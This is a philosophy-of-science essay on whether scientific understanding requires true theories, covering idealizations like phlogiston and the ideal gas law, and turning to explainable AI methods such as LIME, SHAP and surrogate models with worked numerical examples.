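Requiring theories to be true would exclude astrology, but also theories that have helped scientists a great deal. In *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, De Regt and Gijsbers (2017) propose requiring effectiveness instead, which they define as "the tendency to produce useful scientific outcomes of certain kind" (quoted in Gurova, *The Uses of Truth*). These outcomes include correct predictions, successful practical applications and fruitful ideas for further research.

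One of their examples is the phlogiston theory, which eighteenth-century chemists used to explain burning. They thought that things burn by releasing a substance, phlogiston, and that metals turn to powder when heated because they lose it too. Since charcoal burns almost completely away, they inferred that it was rich in phlogiston and that heating the powder with charcoal should turn it back into metal, which it does. Phlogiston does not exist, and things that burn take in oxygen instead. But the theory let chemists treat burning, the powdering of metals and their recovery as one process and its reverse. It also inspired the experiments in which Henry Cavendish isolated hydrogen in 1766 and Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774.

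Newton's theory of gravitation is also false if Einstein was right that gravity is a curvature of space and time and not a force. Astronomers still used it to find Neptune in 1846. Someone who pictures electricity flowing through wires like water through pipes can tell that the current is the same before and after a lamp, even though electricity is not a fluid. De Regt and Gijsbers count all these theories as effective. They exclude astrology and the theory that angels push the planets because neither has produced results like these.

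Applying the condition to their negative examples takes some care. An astronomer who claimed that angels push each planet along one of Kepler's ellipses would predict the planets' positions very well, but the predictions would come entirely from the ellipses and would be the same without the angels. Astrology gave rulers a reason to pay for careful observations of the planets, which later helped astronomers. So the condition has to credit a theory only with results that people reached by reasoning from its claims, not with everything that happened because somebody believed it.

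### Does truth come back in?

Gurova argues that effectiveness still requires some truth. She compares de Regt and Gijsbers with Kareem Khalifa, who is much closer to the factivists but also substitutes effectiveness for truth when he discusses idealizations. The two sides list different marks of effectiveness, but Gurova finds that all of these marks depend on inference. People infer predictions from a theory, base practical applications on those predictions, and control things by inferring what a change would do. If everything that went into these inferences were false, the results could hardly be reliable.

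Gurova also considers whether a theory might work as what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called an inference ticket, a licence to move from one claim to another. Such a licence is neither true nor false. The ideal gas law, for instance, lets a physicist move from the claim that the volume has halved at constant temperature to the claim that the pressure has doubled. The claim about volume has to be true, or the claim about pressure will be right only by luck, but the law only has to be a good licence. She concludes that factivists and non-factivists can be reconciled, since understanding needs some truths but the theory need not be one of them.

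This seems a little too easy, because a theory can reliably lead people from truths to other truths only if the things those truths concern are connected in the right way. If halving a gas's volume reliably doubles its pressure, then its pressure does depend on its volume in that way. Likewise, chemists could rely on charcoal to restore metals because burning and the powdering of metals are the same kind of process, and charcoal reverses the powdering. They were right about this relation even though they were wrong about the substance involved. Effectiveness therefore seems to require truth about how things depend on one another, though not about what they are made of. De Regt and Gijsbers could accept this and still deny that the phlogiston theory is approximately true, because its central claim is that phlogiston exists.

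The fruitfulness of an idea doesn't show that it gives understanding, since even a failed prediction can be fruitful. Nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travels through an ether expected its measured speed to vary with the Earth's motion. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no such variation. Their result became one of the most productive in physics, but that is no reason to think that the ether had helped anyone understand light.

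### Fluent, confident and wrong

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, agrees that understanding is an ability. But people often rely on a feeling to judge whether they understand something, and that feeling is unreliable.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this by asking people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how various devices work. Participants rated their original understanding again after trying to explain some of the devices in detail, after answering questions that experts consider central, and after reading an expert's explanation. The ratings dropped sharply, and many participants were shocked by how little they had known. They were much better at judging how well they knew facts, procedures and stories, so people seem to have particular trouble judging their grasp of explanations. One possible reason is that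 someone who understands what a car's brakes are for may feel that they also know how the brake lines and pads work.

Ylikoski suspects that scientists have the same illusion, although he admits he found little direct research on them. One cause he suggests is that learning a difficult theory takes so much work that a scientist may mistake understanding the theory for understanding the phenomenon. This is particularly awkward for de Regt. People show they understand a theory by drawing the right inferences from it, which they can do even if they know the theory is false. To show they understand the phenomenon, they have to predict it correctly, intervene in it successfully or answer questions about why it happens.

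Someone can make this mistake with the kinetic picture of a gas. If they imagine particles that never attract one another, they can easily predict that steam cooling in a sealed cylinder will press less and less hard on the walls, but they will have no reason to expect it to turn into water. They have reasoned correctly from their theory, and they don't feel that it has stopped applying.

People may not be able to train their feeling of understanding to be more accurate, because research on reading suggests that they find it hard to judge their own comprehension. Ylikoski recommends making explanations more explicit so that others can criticize them. Rewriting an explanation as a formal argument, for example, forces its author to state background assumptions that would otherwise go unnoticed.

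### Testing someone who interprets a network

Chirimuuta reports that the neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli applied the physicists' test to artificial neural networks and concluded that even the people who build the most advanced networks cannot describe a network's behaviour before running it. For these builders, a network is something like de Regt and Dieks's oracle.

Suppose a researcher studies a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. She concludes that it counts approving words, subtracts disapproving ones, and reverses the value of the next such word after "not". This account is intelligible, since she can tell at once that the network will label "not good" as negative and will wrongly do the same for "I could not stop smiling".

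So far she has shown only that she understands her own account. To find out whether she understands the network, she has to run it. If the network labels the second review as positive, her account is wrong somewhere, however well it fits the reviews she based it on. She can also find the activation that seems to carry the reversal, set it to zero, and see whether "not good" becomes positive.

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, thinks explainable AI should aim for this practical kind of understanding. Philosophers have traditionally required explanations to be true, but he thinks true explanations of an opaque network's decisions are out of reach. He therefore drops the requirement and asks whether a simplified model gives particular people the understanding they need. Doctors and parole officers are not computer scientists, so the right simplification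 for them depends on what they already know, what they want to do and how much time they have. Páez compares these simplified models to a subway map, which distorts the distances between stations but must show the right lines and stops. Its users must also know where it is inaccurate.

Páez adopts de Regt and Dieks's idea that people show understanding by working out what would happen in other circumstances. He doesn't think changing a network's inputs and watching its outputs is enough, because this gives people only weakly supported generalizations. He thinks people also need some grasp of how the network works.

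The truth about a network is more accessible than Páez claims. He appeals partly to randomness in training, but the weights are normally fixed by the time anyone asks about a decision. A true account of the decision therefore exists, though it is far too long for anyone to follow. The case for simplification thus rests on human limits, as Potochnik's does, and researchers can check a simplified account against the network as well as ask whether users find it helpful.

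This matters because, as Páez himself warns, simplified models can make people wrongly believe that they understand. He cites an experiment in which Huysmans and colleagues had 51 graduate business students solve credit-scoring problems using tables, trees or rules. The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables. But a student could answer every question correctly from a table that misrepresented the network behind it.

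### Must accurate models be harder to understand?

Chirimuuta argues that neuroscience now faces a trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding. In her examples, researchers want to understand the brain, and the artificial neural network is a model of what the brain computes. Some devices, for example, record from neurons in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, and use the recordings to move a robotic arm or a cursor. For nearly three decades researchers did this with a simple model in which each neuron has a preferred direction and fires more when the intended movement is closer to it. The device finds the intended movement by adding up the preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire more. If a neuron that prefers "down" has three times the weight of one that prefers "left", anybody can see without calculating that the movement will be mostly down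 and slightly left (about 18 degrees from straight down).

This model is false, for instance in assuming that the preferred directions are spread evenly. Networks trained on the recordings control movement faster and more accurately, but their builders cannot describe how firing relates to movement. Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in vision, where networks predict how cells respond to photographs and films on which the simpler models fail.

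Chirimuuta does not expect better methods of analysis to remove the conflict. Even if somebody wrote out the equation that a trained network computes, it would have so many terms, related in such complicated ways, that a neuroscientist could not see what changing one of them would do. The older models are easier to understand, partly because they mostly add things up and partly because they start from an explicit hypothesis about what the neurons are doing. But this simplicity prevents them from matching what the neurons compute. She concludes that a nonfactive account of understanding fits these cases better, since the less accurate models provide more understanding.

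The simple model's practical success is weak evidence for this. Chirimuuta notes that the error about preferred directions does little harm when the device operates in real time, probably because users see the cursor drifting and correct for it. If so, the model works partly because users correct its errors. It would then have the successful application that de Regt and Gijsbers require without giving anyone a better understanding of the motor cortex.

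Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta has confused understanding a model with using the model to understand the brain. They imagine Bob, who predicts a system's behaviour by adding two quantities, and Alice, whose model adds five after multiplying each by a different number. Alice multiplies the first four by 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, sometimes mixes up these numbers, and always forgets the fifth quantity. If her model is exact, the missing multiplier is 0.1, and the quantities are 10, 10, 30, 10 and 10, then the correct answer is 41. Alice gets 40 when she doesn't mix up the numbers, while Bob, who adds the first two quantities, gets 20. Alice will also expect a change if the third quantity rises, and Bob will not. She therefore understands the system better than Bob does, even though he understands his model perfectly.

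Crook and Kästner are right about the distinction, which Ylikoski also draws. But their example is too favorable to complicated models, because Alice's model only adds things up, so forgetting a small term causes a small error. In a network, the effect of one quantity may depend on thousands of others, and someone who understands only part of the network may get nothing right. Crook and Kästner accept that we can learn only from experience whether complex models deepen people's understanding in practice.

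Their best evidence comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Cammarata and colleagues studied the part that detects curves, which has more than 50,000 parameters, and found that it carries out an algorithm they could describe in a few sentences. They understood the algorithm well enough to rebuild that part of the network from scratch. Willeke and colleagues later noticed that some neurons in InceptionV1, which was not designed as a model of the brain, respond to much the same patterns as cells in a macaque's visual cortex. They proposed using such networks to suggest experiments on monkeys.

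So an accurate network does not have to stay opaque. Still, the researchers understood this one through a few sentences that leave out almost everything about the 50,000 numbers, so Chirimuuta seems to be right that people need something simple to reason with. But they can extract a simple account from an accurate network and check it against that network, rather than start with a crude model and put up with its errors.

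## The reply that only the true parts of a model explain

Philosophers who think understanding requires truth can agree that scientists learn a great deal from false models, but they deny that the false parts explain anything. They then have to say what those parts contribute instead, and they have given several answers.

### Factors that make no difference

Michael Strevens's answer relies on the idea of a difference-maker, a factor that, if changed or removed, would change whether the thing to be explained occurs. *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross 2021) describes an example that Strevens takes from Wesley Salmon. A stray baseball breaks a window while the players are shouting. The shouts make the glass vibrate slightly, so both they and the ball are part of the causal history of the breakage. But the window would have broken without the shouts and not without the ball, so a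 good explanation mentions the ball and leaves out the shouts.

For Strevens, one part of an idealized model describes difference-makers and has to be accurate, and the other consists of idealizations. The idealizations indicate which factors make no difference, although they look like false claims about the world. A physicist who sets the forces between gas particles to zero is conveying that those forces do not affect whether the gas law approximately holds. In a passage that Ross quotes, Strevens writes that an idealized explanation "correctly represents certain actual factors as not making a difference". He thinks this makes it better than a fully accurate explanation.

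Whether a factor makes a difference depends on how precisely one describes the thing to be explained. The shouts did not affect whether the window broke, but they may have affected where the splinters landed.

Ross lists Strevens among philosophers sympathetic to strict factivism, but Doyle and colleagues count him as a non-factivist because he thinks idealized models explain at least as well as models that contain only truths. They suggest that he is answering two questions, one about what physicists may accept in a derivation and one about what they should believe. Physicists may accept that particles do not interact, but they should believe that the interactions make no difference.

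### Convenience

Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) starts from the traditional view that understanding something is simply knowing an explanation of it. Khalifa thinks philosophers should revise this view but not abandon it. As Potochnik summarizes his position, understanding something requires believing an approximately true explanation of it, and idealizations are scaffolding that helps people reach one.

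This is a form of quasi-factivism. Other quasi-factivists say that a person's central claims must be true but peripheral ones may be false. Doyle and colleagues complain that nobody has clearly distinguished the two, so a quasi-factivist can dismiss any inconvenient idealization as peripheral. Khalifa's version is less open to this complaint. A physicist does not believe that particles never interact, so that claim is not part of the explanation that has to be approximately true.

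Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, go further and argue that the false parts of a model add only convenience. They first describe the idealization as making calculation easier or drawing attention to something. They then show that a more accurate model could provide the same knowledge, though with more work. Finally, they argue that the idealized model succeeds only where it approximates the accurate one.

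One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents of two types live on a board, and each moves to the nearest free square unless at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. The board ends up segregated, although every agent would have been content in a minority. The agents are always free to move, whereas Baltimore once had laws that prohibited integration. Researchers later built models that use preferences taken from surveys and allow for differences in age, income and education, and they also found that people's preferences for similar neighbours contribute to segregation. If the evidence had shown that racist institutions and prejudice caused all actual segregation, there would be no reason to think that Schelling had found one of its causes. Spence's model of education also needs outside evidence.

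Sullivan and Khalifa are right that an idealization cannot justify its own use, but it is less clear that it contributes only convenience. They imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community that has banished him. The pretence leads these people to a truth, but it would be odd to credit it with any value as a source of knowledge. However, any other silly story would have served them equally well, whereas the assumption that particles do not interact lets the sum over states in the derivation split into one factor per particle.

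Khalifa co-wrote Doyle and colleagues' defence of non-factivism, which uses the same derivation of the gas law. But in a footnote to his paper with Sullivan, he rejects that defence's assumption that easier calculation and salience have epistemic value. Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that existing examples can be read their way, which leaves their opponents to find a better example.

### Extracting truths

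In *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, Lawler (2019) calls her position the extraction view. On this view, people use a false model to obtain truths, and only those truths are part of their understanding. For example, a physicist may use imaginary particles to work out that halving the volume of some nitrogen will roughly double its pressure. The physicist's understanding then includes the conclusion about nitrogen but not the imaginary particles.

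According to Spagnesi's *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, Christopher Pincock holds the stricter view that each idealization must be partly true, so that a wholly true derivation of the same general conclusion underlies the idealized one.

Ross argues that people can recover true beliefs from a false theory even if they don't know it is false. He uses Elgin's example of an eight-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. Elgin thinks the child still understands evolution better than someone who believes humans evolved from butterflies. A strict factivist can reply that the child has picked up some truths along with the error, such as that humans and apes are related.

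But it can't be enough for a model to produce truths. Spagnesi imagines an unreliable astrological model that happens to produce true explanations, and denies that it would give anyone genuine understanding. He proposes that scientists must also use a model as a standard, by systematically comparing real cases with it and learning from the differences. Physicists do this when they measure PV/RT for a mole of gas. The value is 1 for an ideal gas, so any difference from 1 shows how far the real gas departs from the model.

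### How much do the interactions matter?

The virial equation gives the size of this departure. For one mole of gas, it is

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

V is the molar volume, the space that one mole occupies. B represents interactions between pairs of molecules, and C represents interactions among three. For nitrogen at 300 kelvin, B is roughly −4.5 cm³ per mole and C is roughly 1,500 cm⁶ per mole squared. The table uses these rounded values and ignores the later terms, which are small at these pressures.

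| Pressure | Molar volume | Effect of pairs, B/V | Effect of triplets, C/V² | Departure from the ideal gas law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bar | about 24,900 cm³ | −0.018% | +0.0002% | −0.018% |
| 75 bar | about 333 cm³ | −1.35% | +1.35% | about 0 |
| 100 bar | about 251 cm³ | −1.8% | +2.4% | +0.6% |

At 1 bar, close to ordinary atmospheric pressure, both sides can use the result. Sullivan and Khalifa can say that the virial equation itself shows how little the interactions matter, so nobody has to pretend that there are none. Elgin can say that a correction of two parts in 10,000 is the kind of detail to leave out.

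At 100 bar the ideal gas law is still accurate to within 1%, mainly because the effects of pair and triplet interactions, about 2% each, have opposite signs. Near 75 bar these effects cancel almost completely. A physicist who relied on the simple derivation there would get the right pressure but wrongly conclude that the interactions were negligible.

This also complicates the idea of a difference-maker. At 75 bar, removing all the interactions would leave the pressure almost unchanged, but removing only the effect of triplets would lower it by more than 1%. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice 2019) reports that Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealization harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. Ignoring the interactions at 75 bar passes this test, but it hides two effects that a physicist would need to know about, because they stop cancelling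 as the pressure rises. By 200 bar, the ideal gas law is wrong by more than 5%.

Catherine Elgin could reply that the simple model still predicts the pressure at 75 bar but is no longer true enough to explain it. That seems correct, though physicists need the more accurate equation to find this out.

### Is the accurate derivation free of falsehoods?

Doyle and colleagues reply that the longer route also relies on a false idealization. They argue that to derive the ideal gas law from the virial equation, physicists have to let the volume and the number of particles grow to infinity while keeping the ratio between them constant, and no real gas is infinite.

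However, enlarging the gas in this way does not remove the corrections. Twice as much nitrogen in a cylinder twice as large has the same molar volume and therefore the same B/V. The corrections shrink when the gas gets thinner. Physicists take the limit of an infinite gas earlier, when they derive the virial equation and neglect the effects of the cylinder's walls, which are tiny in practice. Doyle and colleagues acknowledge that Norton does not regard this use of an infinite limit as an idealization. Physicists can also say that nitrogen at 1 bar obeys the ideal gas law to about two parts in 10,000 without taking a limit.

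Doyle and colleagues' other argument compares the two derivations directly. The simple one is easier and shows more clearly that the interactions are irrelevant, while the virial equation shows more clearly why they are. Both explain the law, and both help scientists build new models. Doyle and colleagues call the result mixed, which is enough to meet their Parity Condition. That verdict is reasonable for a thin gas but too generous to the simple derivation for nitrogen at 75 bar, because the interactions are relevant there and the simple derivation presents them as irrelevant.

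### Replacing falsehoods with truths

Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, argues that defenders of truth can do without the falsehoods. They can replace "PV = nRT" with the claim that PV is approximately nRT. The claim that molecules have no size isn't even approximately true, but they can replace it with the claim that molecules have a size that makes no difference at low pressure and high temperature. People who realize that an assumption is an idealization already grasp a truth of this kind. It is hard to deny that they understand more than people who take the assumption literally.

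Nawar also answers Elgin's worry that stating a law's limits will suggest it is useless beyond them. A speaker can add that the law is a good rule of thumb in other cases too. Even if scientists could not do without false assumptions, Nawar thinks a defender of truth could tell them, as Elgin does, to use the assumptions without believing them, in order to reach true beliefs.

This is a good defence, and it shows that people can use falsehoods without giving up truth as the goal. But finding the right truth to replace a falsehood takes some care. For nitrogen at 300 kelvin, PV is within 1% of nRT from 1 to 100 bar, but the claim that the interactions make no difference is reasonable at 1 bar and misleading at 75. Scientists may also have to use a false model before they know which truth should replace it, as they did with liquid helium. Nawar can accept this, because a falsehood that leads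 people to truths would still be valuable as a means.

He admits that defenders of truth still need to explain why some truths are worth more than others, and why a claim that is nearly true is better than one that is far from true. Philosophers have tried to define closeness to the truth precisely, but their definitions face serious objections.

### Models that do not come apart

Rice thinks that many accounts of models, including Strevens's, depend on three assumptions that scientific models often fail to meet:

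1. The features of the target that matter to the phenomenon can be separated from those that do not.
2. What the accurate parts of the model contribute can be separated from what the inaccurate parts contribute.
3. In a successful model, the accurate parts correspond to the features that matter, and the inaccurate parts distort only the others.

According to Rice, a typical idealized model misrepresents most of its target, including very important causes. Scientists adopt its assumptions because they make powerful mathematical techniques available, and these assumptions work together. This would also limit what robustness can show, because crediting the agreement of several models to a structure they share requires separating what that structure contributes from everything else.

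The derivation of the gas law is a simple example. Its first step requires the false assumption that particles do not interact, and the true premises alone do not yield even part of the conclusion. But a physicist can replace that assumption with a description of the interactions and obtain the virial equation, so this example is not a problem for Sullivan and Khalifa.

Liquid helium-4 is a harder case for them, because the model that predicts its new phase leaves out interactions that are strong in the real liquid. Strevens could say that the interactions affect the temperature of the transition but not whether it happens. This may be right, but the simple model cannot establish it.

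Rice instead appeals to universality, the fact that systems with very different details can behave in the same way, as different liquids do when they drip from a tap. A model can share a pattern of behaviour with its target even if the pattern arises for different reasons in each. People can then use the model to work out how the target would respond to a change.

In a later paper, *Understanding Realism*, Rice accepts that the best models are inaccurate throughout but argues that the understanding they provide is factive, because it consists in grasping true information about what is possible and what would happen under other conditions. Rice's objection therefore counts much more against Strevens and Pincock, who look for truth within the model, than against Lawler, who only requires the model to yield truths. But if scientists cannot trace a conclusion back to an accurate part of the model,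 they need some other reason to trust that conclusion.

### Why scientists keep idealized explanations

Potochnik argues that the view that explanations must be true makes ordinary scientific practice hard to understand, though she does not claim to refute it. Scientists keep using the ideal gas law when more realistic treatments are available. Biologists use game theory to explain why two species cooperate, on the false assumption that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success, although they have models that describe inheritance more accurately. She thinks that if explanations aimed at truth or approximate truth, scientists should be trying to replace these models.

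Potochnik thinks scientists keep the false assumptions because they bring out a pattern. Game theory shows how cooperation can benefit everyone involved, whether they are bacteria or governments. Adding the genetics of one species would make the explanation more accurate for that species but lose the general pattern. She also thinks the assumption about inheritance is informative in itself, because it indicates that the way a species really inherits its traits does not stop it from fitting the pattern. This is very close to Strevens's view of factors that make no difference.

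Both sides would expect these explanations to persist, so their persistence is weak evidence. Sullivan and Khalifa say that scientists may keep an idealization forever because it is convenient. Engineers still use 3.14 for π, for example, though nobody thinks the error helps them understand circles.

Potochnik's better argument starts from the fact that scientists explain the same events in different ways. In North America, mountain bluebirds settle in areas burned by wildfire, and more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. One biologist may ask how access to resources draws the western bluebirds in, and another may ask why some of them move while others stay. These questions call for different simplifications, and a single, more accurate account of everything would not necessarily answer either one better.

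A defender of truth can say that each biologist is looking for truths about a different pattern. Potochnik objects that scientists want to explain the phenomenon itself, and that no real gas consists of points that do not interact. But the claim that a particular gas fits the pattern to within 1% is also about the phenomenon, and it can be true.

### What still divides the two sides

According to Potochnik, almost everyone in this debate agrees that idealizations aid understanding and that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy. She wants to keep that standard, but she denies that everything contributing to an explanation must be true. Elgin requires a target to have the features that a model exemplifies, and de Regt and Gijsbers's condition of effectiveness seems to require truth about how things depend on one another. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* suggests that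 even Elgin is best read as valuing falsehoods only as a means, which would put her close to Lawler.

Potochnik and Lawler still disagree about whether a false assumption is part of an explanation. Potochnik thinks it is, because the assumption conveys something about the target by representing it as simpler than it is. Lawler thinks the assumption is only a way of reaching the explanation.

They also disagree about whether making something easier for people to grasp is an epistemic achievement. Sullivan and Khalifa call a model legible if people can follow it. They grant that people may be unable to understand a phenomenon through an illegible model, but deny that this gives legibility epistemic value. Potochnik replies, in effect, that understanding is a state of mind as well as an epistemic success, so whatever helps produce it has epistemic value. This part of the dispute seems to be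 largely about the word "epistemic", since both sides would tell a physicist to use the simple derivation for a thin gas and avoid it for a dense one.

### What an interpreter has to vouch for

The dispute matters more to someone who has to defend an explanation of a neural network. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network labels film reviews by counting approving and disapproving words, with a reversal after "not". If Strevens is right, by leaving out everything else the network computes, she is claiming that none of it affects the label. She should also be able to say which parts of her account describe the network and which only mark something as irrelevant. On Lawler's view, she has to defend only the conclusions she draws, for instance that removing a particular activation will stop the network from reversing "not good". If networks resemble the models that Rice describes, she may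 not be able to divide her account into true and false parts.

She probably does not need to. But she has to say which claims she is making about the network, and for which inputs, so that others can test them. Correct labels are not enough, for the same reason that a correct pressure was not enough at 75 bar. Suppose that one component of the network pushes long reviews towards "positive" and another pushes them equally hard towards "negative". Her account mentions neither, yet it predicts every label. If she sets both components to zero, no label changes, and she may conclude that they do nothing. If an engineer trusts her and removes only one of them, the network will start to mislabel long reviews.

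## Simple stand-ins for a trained network's decisions

The researcher with the film reviews worked out her account of the network herself. A bank that uses a network to decide on thousands of loans cannot do this for every applicant, so it may use software to produce explanations. The software usually treats the network as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs and ignoring its weights and activations. It then fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to those outputs. A global surrogate covers every input the network might receive, while a local one covers only inputs that resemble a particular case.

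### Fitting a model to one decision

The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any classifier. Suppose that a network labels a film review as positive and somebody wants to know which words were responsible. LIME works in four steps:

1. Make thousands of copies of the review, deleting different words at random from each.
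2. Run the network on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original review.
4. Fit a linear model, which adds up one number for each word still present, so that it matches the network's outputs as well as possible on the copies with the most weight.

The user sees a short list of words with their numbers. For a photograph, the software greys out patches instead of deleting words.

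Written as a formula, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the network and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L is the misfit, which is the sum over all the copies z of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = e^(−D²/σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of about 0.37, and a copy twice as far away gets about 0.02, so whoever sets σ decides how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers. Ribeiro and colleagues use the penalty to limit the number of words in an explanation, with a limit of ten in their simulated tests.

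The cap makes the explanation short, but the linear model is also an idealization. It treats every word as having a separate effect, although "good" has a different effect after "not". Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no linear model that fits if the network is too irregular even near the case being explained, and they suggest reporting how well the model fits.

LIME's developers first tested it on classifiers so simple that the important words were already known, and it found more than 90% of those words. Nobody can run this test on a network whose important words are unknown. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its decisions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine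 learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The change is large, though some of it may have come from looking twice, since the same students answered both times. Snow was also an easy case because it fills recognizable patches of a photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME could not explain in this way why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", since the colour is not confined to particular patches.

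Because LIME's copies are random, running it again on the same case can produce different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that comes from fitting LIME's model.

### Two accounts of one multiplication

The function f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2 is much simpler than a network and shows what a local surrogate gets right and wrong. In Ribeiro and colleagues' linear models, each variable indicates only whether a part of the input is present, but the same method can work with numerical inputs if the software raises and lowers their values.

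At the point (3, 1) the output is 3. Moving each input up or down by 1 gives the samples (2, 0), (2, 2), (4, 0) and (4, 2), with outputs of 0, 4, 0 and 8. All four are equally far from (3, 1), so they have equal weight, and the linear model that fits them best is x1 + 3x2 − 3. It is off by 1 on each sample. If the inputs move by only 0.1, the best model is the same and its errors shrink to 0.01.

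At (1, 3) the output is also 3, but the best linear model is 3x1 + x2 − 3. Someone who sees only the explanation for (3, 1) will think x2 matters three times as much as x1, and someone who sees only the one for (1, 3) will think the opposite. Both are right about small changes to their own case. However, each model predicts 7 at the other point, where the true output is 3. Neither model contains the general rule that the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other.

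*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, LIME's main rival. Unlike LIME, SHAP takes the difference between the output for this case and the output one would expect without knowing the inputs, and divides it among the inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's contribution over every possible order. This average, called the Shapley value, comes from game theory.

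Suppose a missing input counts as 0. At (3, 1), whichever input comes first adds nothing, because the other is still 0, and whichever comes second adds 3. Each input therefore gets 1.5. Suppose instead that the two inputs vary independently and each is 1 on average, so the expected output is 1. Then x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 0, because x2 has its average value and does not help explain why the output is above average.

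| | At (3, 1) | At (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Local linear model | x1 + 3x2 − 3 | 3x1 + x2 − 3 |
| That model's prediction at the other point | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP values for x1 and x2 if missing inputs count as 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| SHAP values for x1 and x2 if each input averages 1 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three desirable properties. The numbers add up to the difference between the actual output and the expected output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. But the proof assumes a choice of what replaces a missing input, and the last two rows of the table show how much the results depend on that choice.

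A global surrogate might be a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Suppose that a network outputs x1 times x2, that both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and that the tree asks whether each is above 2. The tree's best predictions are 1 if neither is, 3 if one is, and 9 if both are. These predictions are crude, but they show that moving x1 from low to high adds 2 when x2 is low and 6 when x2 is high. In the best linear model for the whole range, 2x1 + 2x2 − 4, x1 always has the same effect. The linear model accounts for about 86% of the variation in the output, and the tree for only about 72%. Someone who chose the surrogate with the closest fit would therefore choose the linear model, even though it doesn't show that the effect of each input depends on the other.

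### Must the explanations be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should not rely on surrogates for important decisions because "Explanations must be wrong." If a simple model matched the black box completely, people could use it instead of the black box. So any surrogate worth having must sometimes be inaccurate. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

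This argument works better against global surrogates than local ones. A local surrogate could match the network perfectly near one case and still be unable to replace it elsewhere. People can also compare a surrogate's decisions with the network's to find the 10% of cases in which they disagree, but cases in which the surrogate agrees for the wrong reasons are harder to detect.

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again after their release. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores as a surrogate, found that the surrogate depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. A surrogate could then predict the scores well from a person's race even if COMPAS never used it. Rudin suggests calling surrogates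 "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

That is good advice for a surrogate that nobody has tested in any other way. The correlation still matters, because a program that never uses race can treat racial groups differently. But a judge who wants to know what the program calculates needs to know whether it uses race or its output is only correlated with race.

Rudin prefers to use models that people can follow in the first place. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Where such rules exist, a surrogate is unnecessary. But nobody has found a few rules that can do what a large language model does, so people who want to understand one still have to simplify it.

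### Explanation or rationalization

Some critics accuse LIME and similar methods of rationalizing a network's decisions, which means giving plausible reasons that were not the real ones. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, summarizes their argument: the surrogate does not calculate the same function as the network and does not always give the same answers, so it probably provides no significant understanding.

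Fleisher accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, because the ideal gas law has the same two faults and still gives people understanding. He argues that LIME's distortions help users in the same ways as scientific idealizations do. They make the model simple enough to follow. They show what makes no difference, as when LIME greys out everything in a photograph except a cat's face. They also let users concentrate on the causes they care about. Someone refused a loan may care more about how a slightly higher income would affect the decision than about what would happen if all their debts were ten times larger.

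Fleisher is right that neither fault is enough to condemn LIME. But his comparison with the gas law is weaker on flagging irrelevant factors. Physicists know that particles interact, and they have independent reasons to think the interactions hardly matter in a thin gas. A user who sees a greyed-out patch has no such reasons to dismiss it. The patch may be irrelevant, but it may also have been left out because the explanation's length is capped, or it may matter only when it changes a lot.

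In the multiplication example, if the cap allows only one input, the explanation at (3, 1) will keep x2 and leave out x1. A user who takes the omission as a flag that x1 makes no difference will be misled, because setting x1 to 0 changes the output from 3 to 0.

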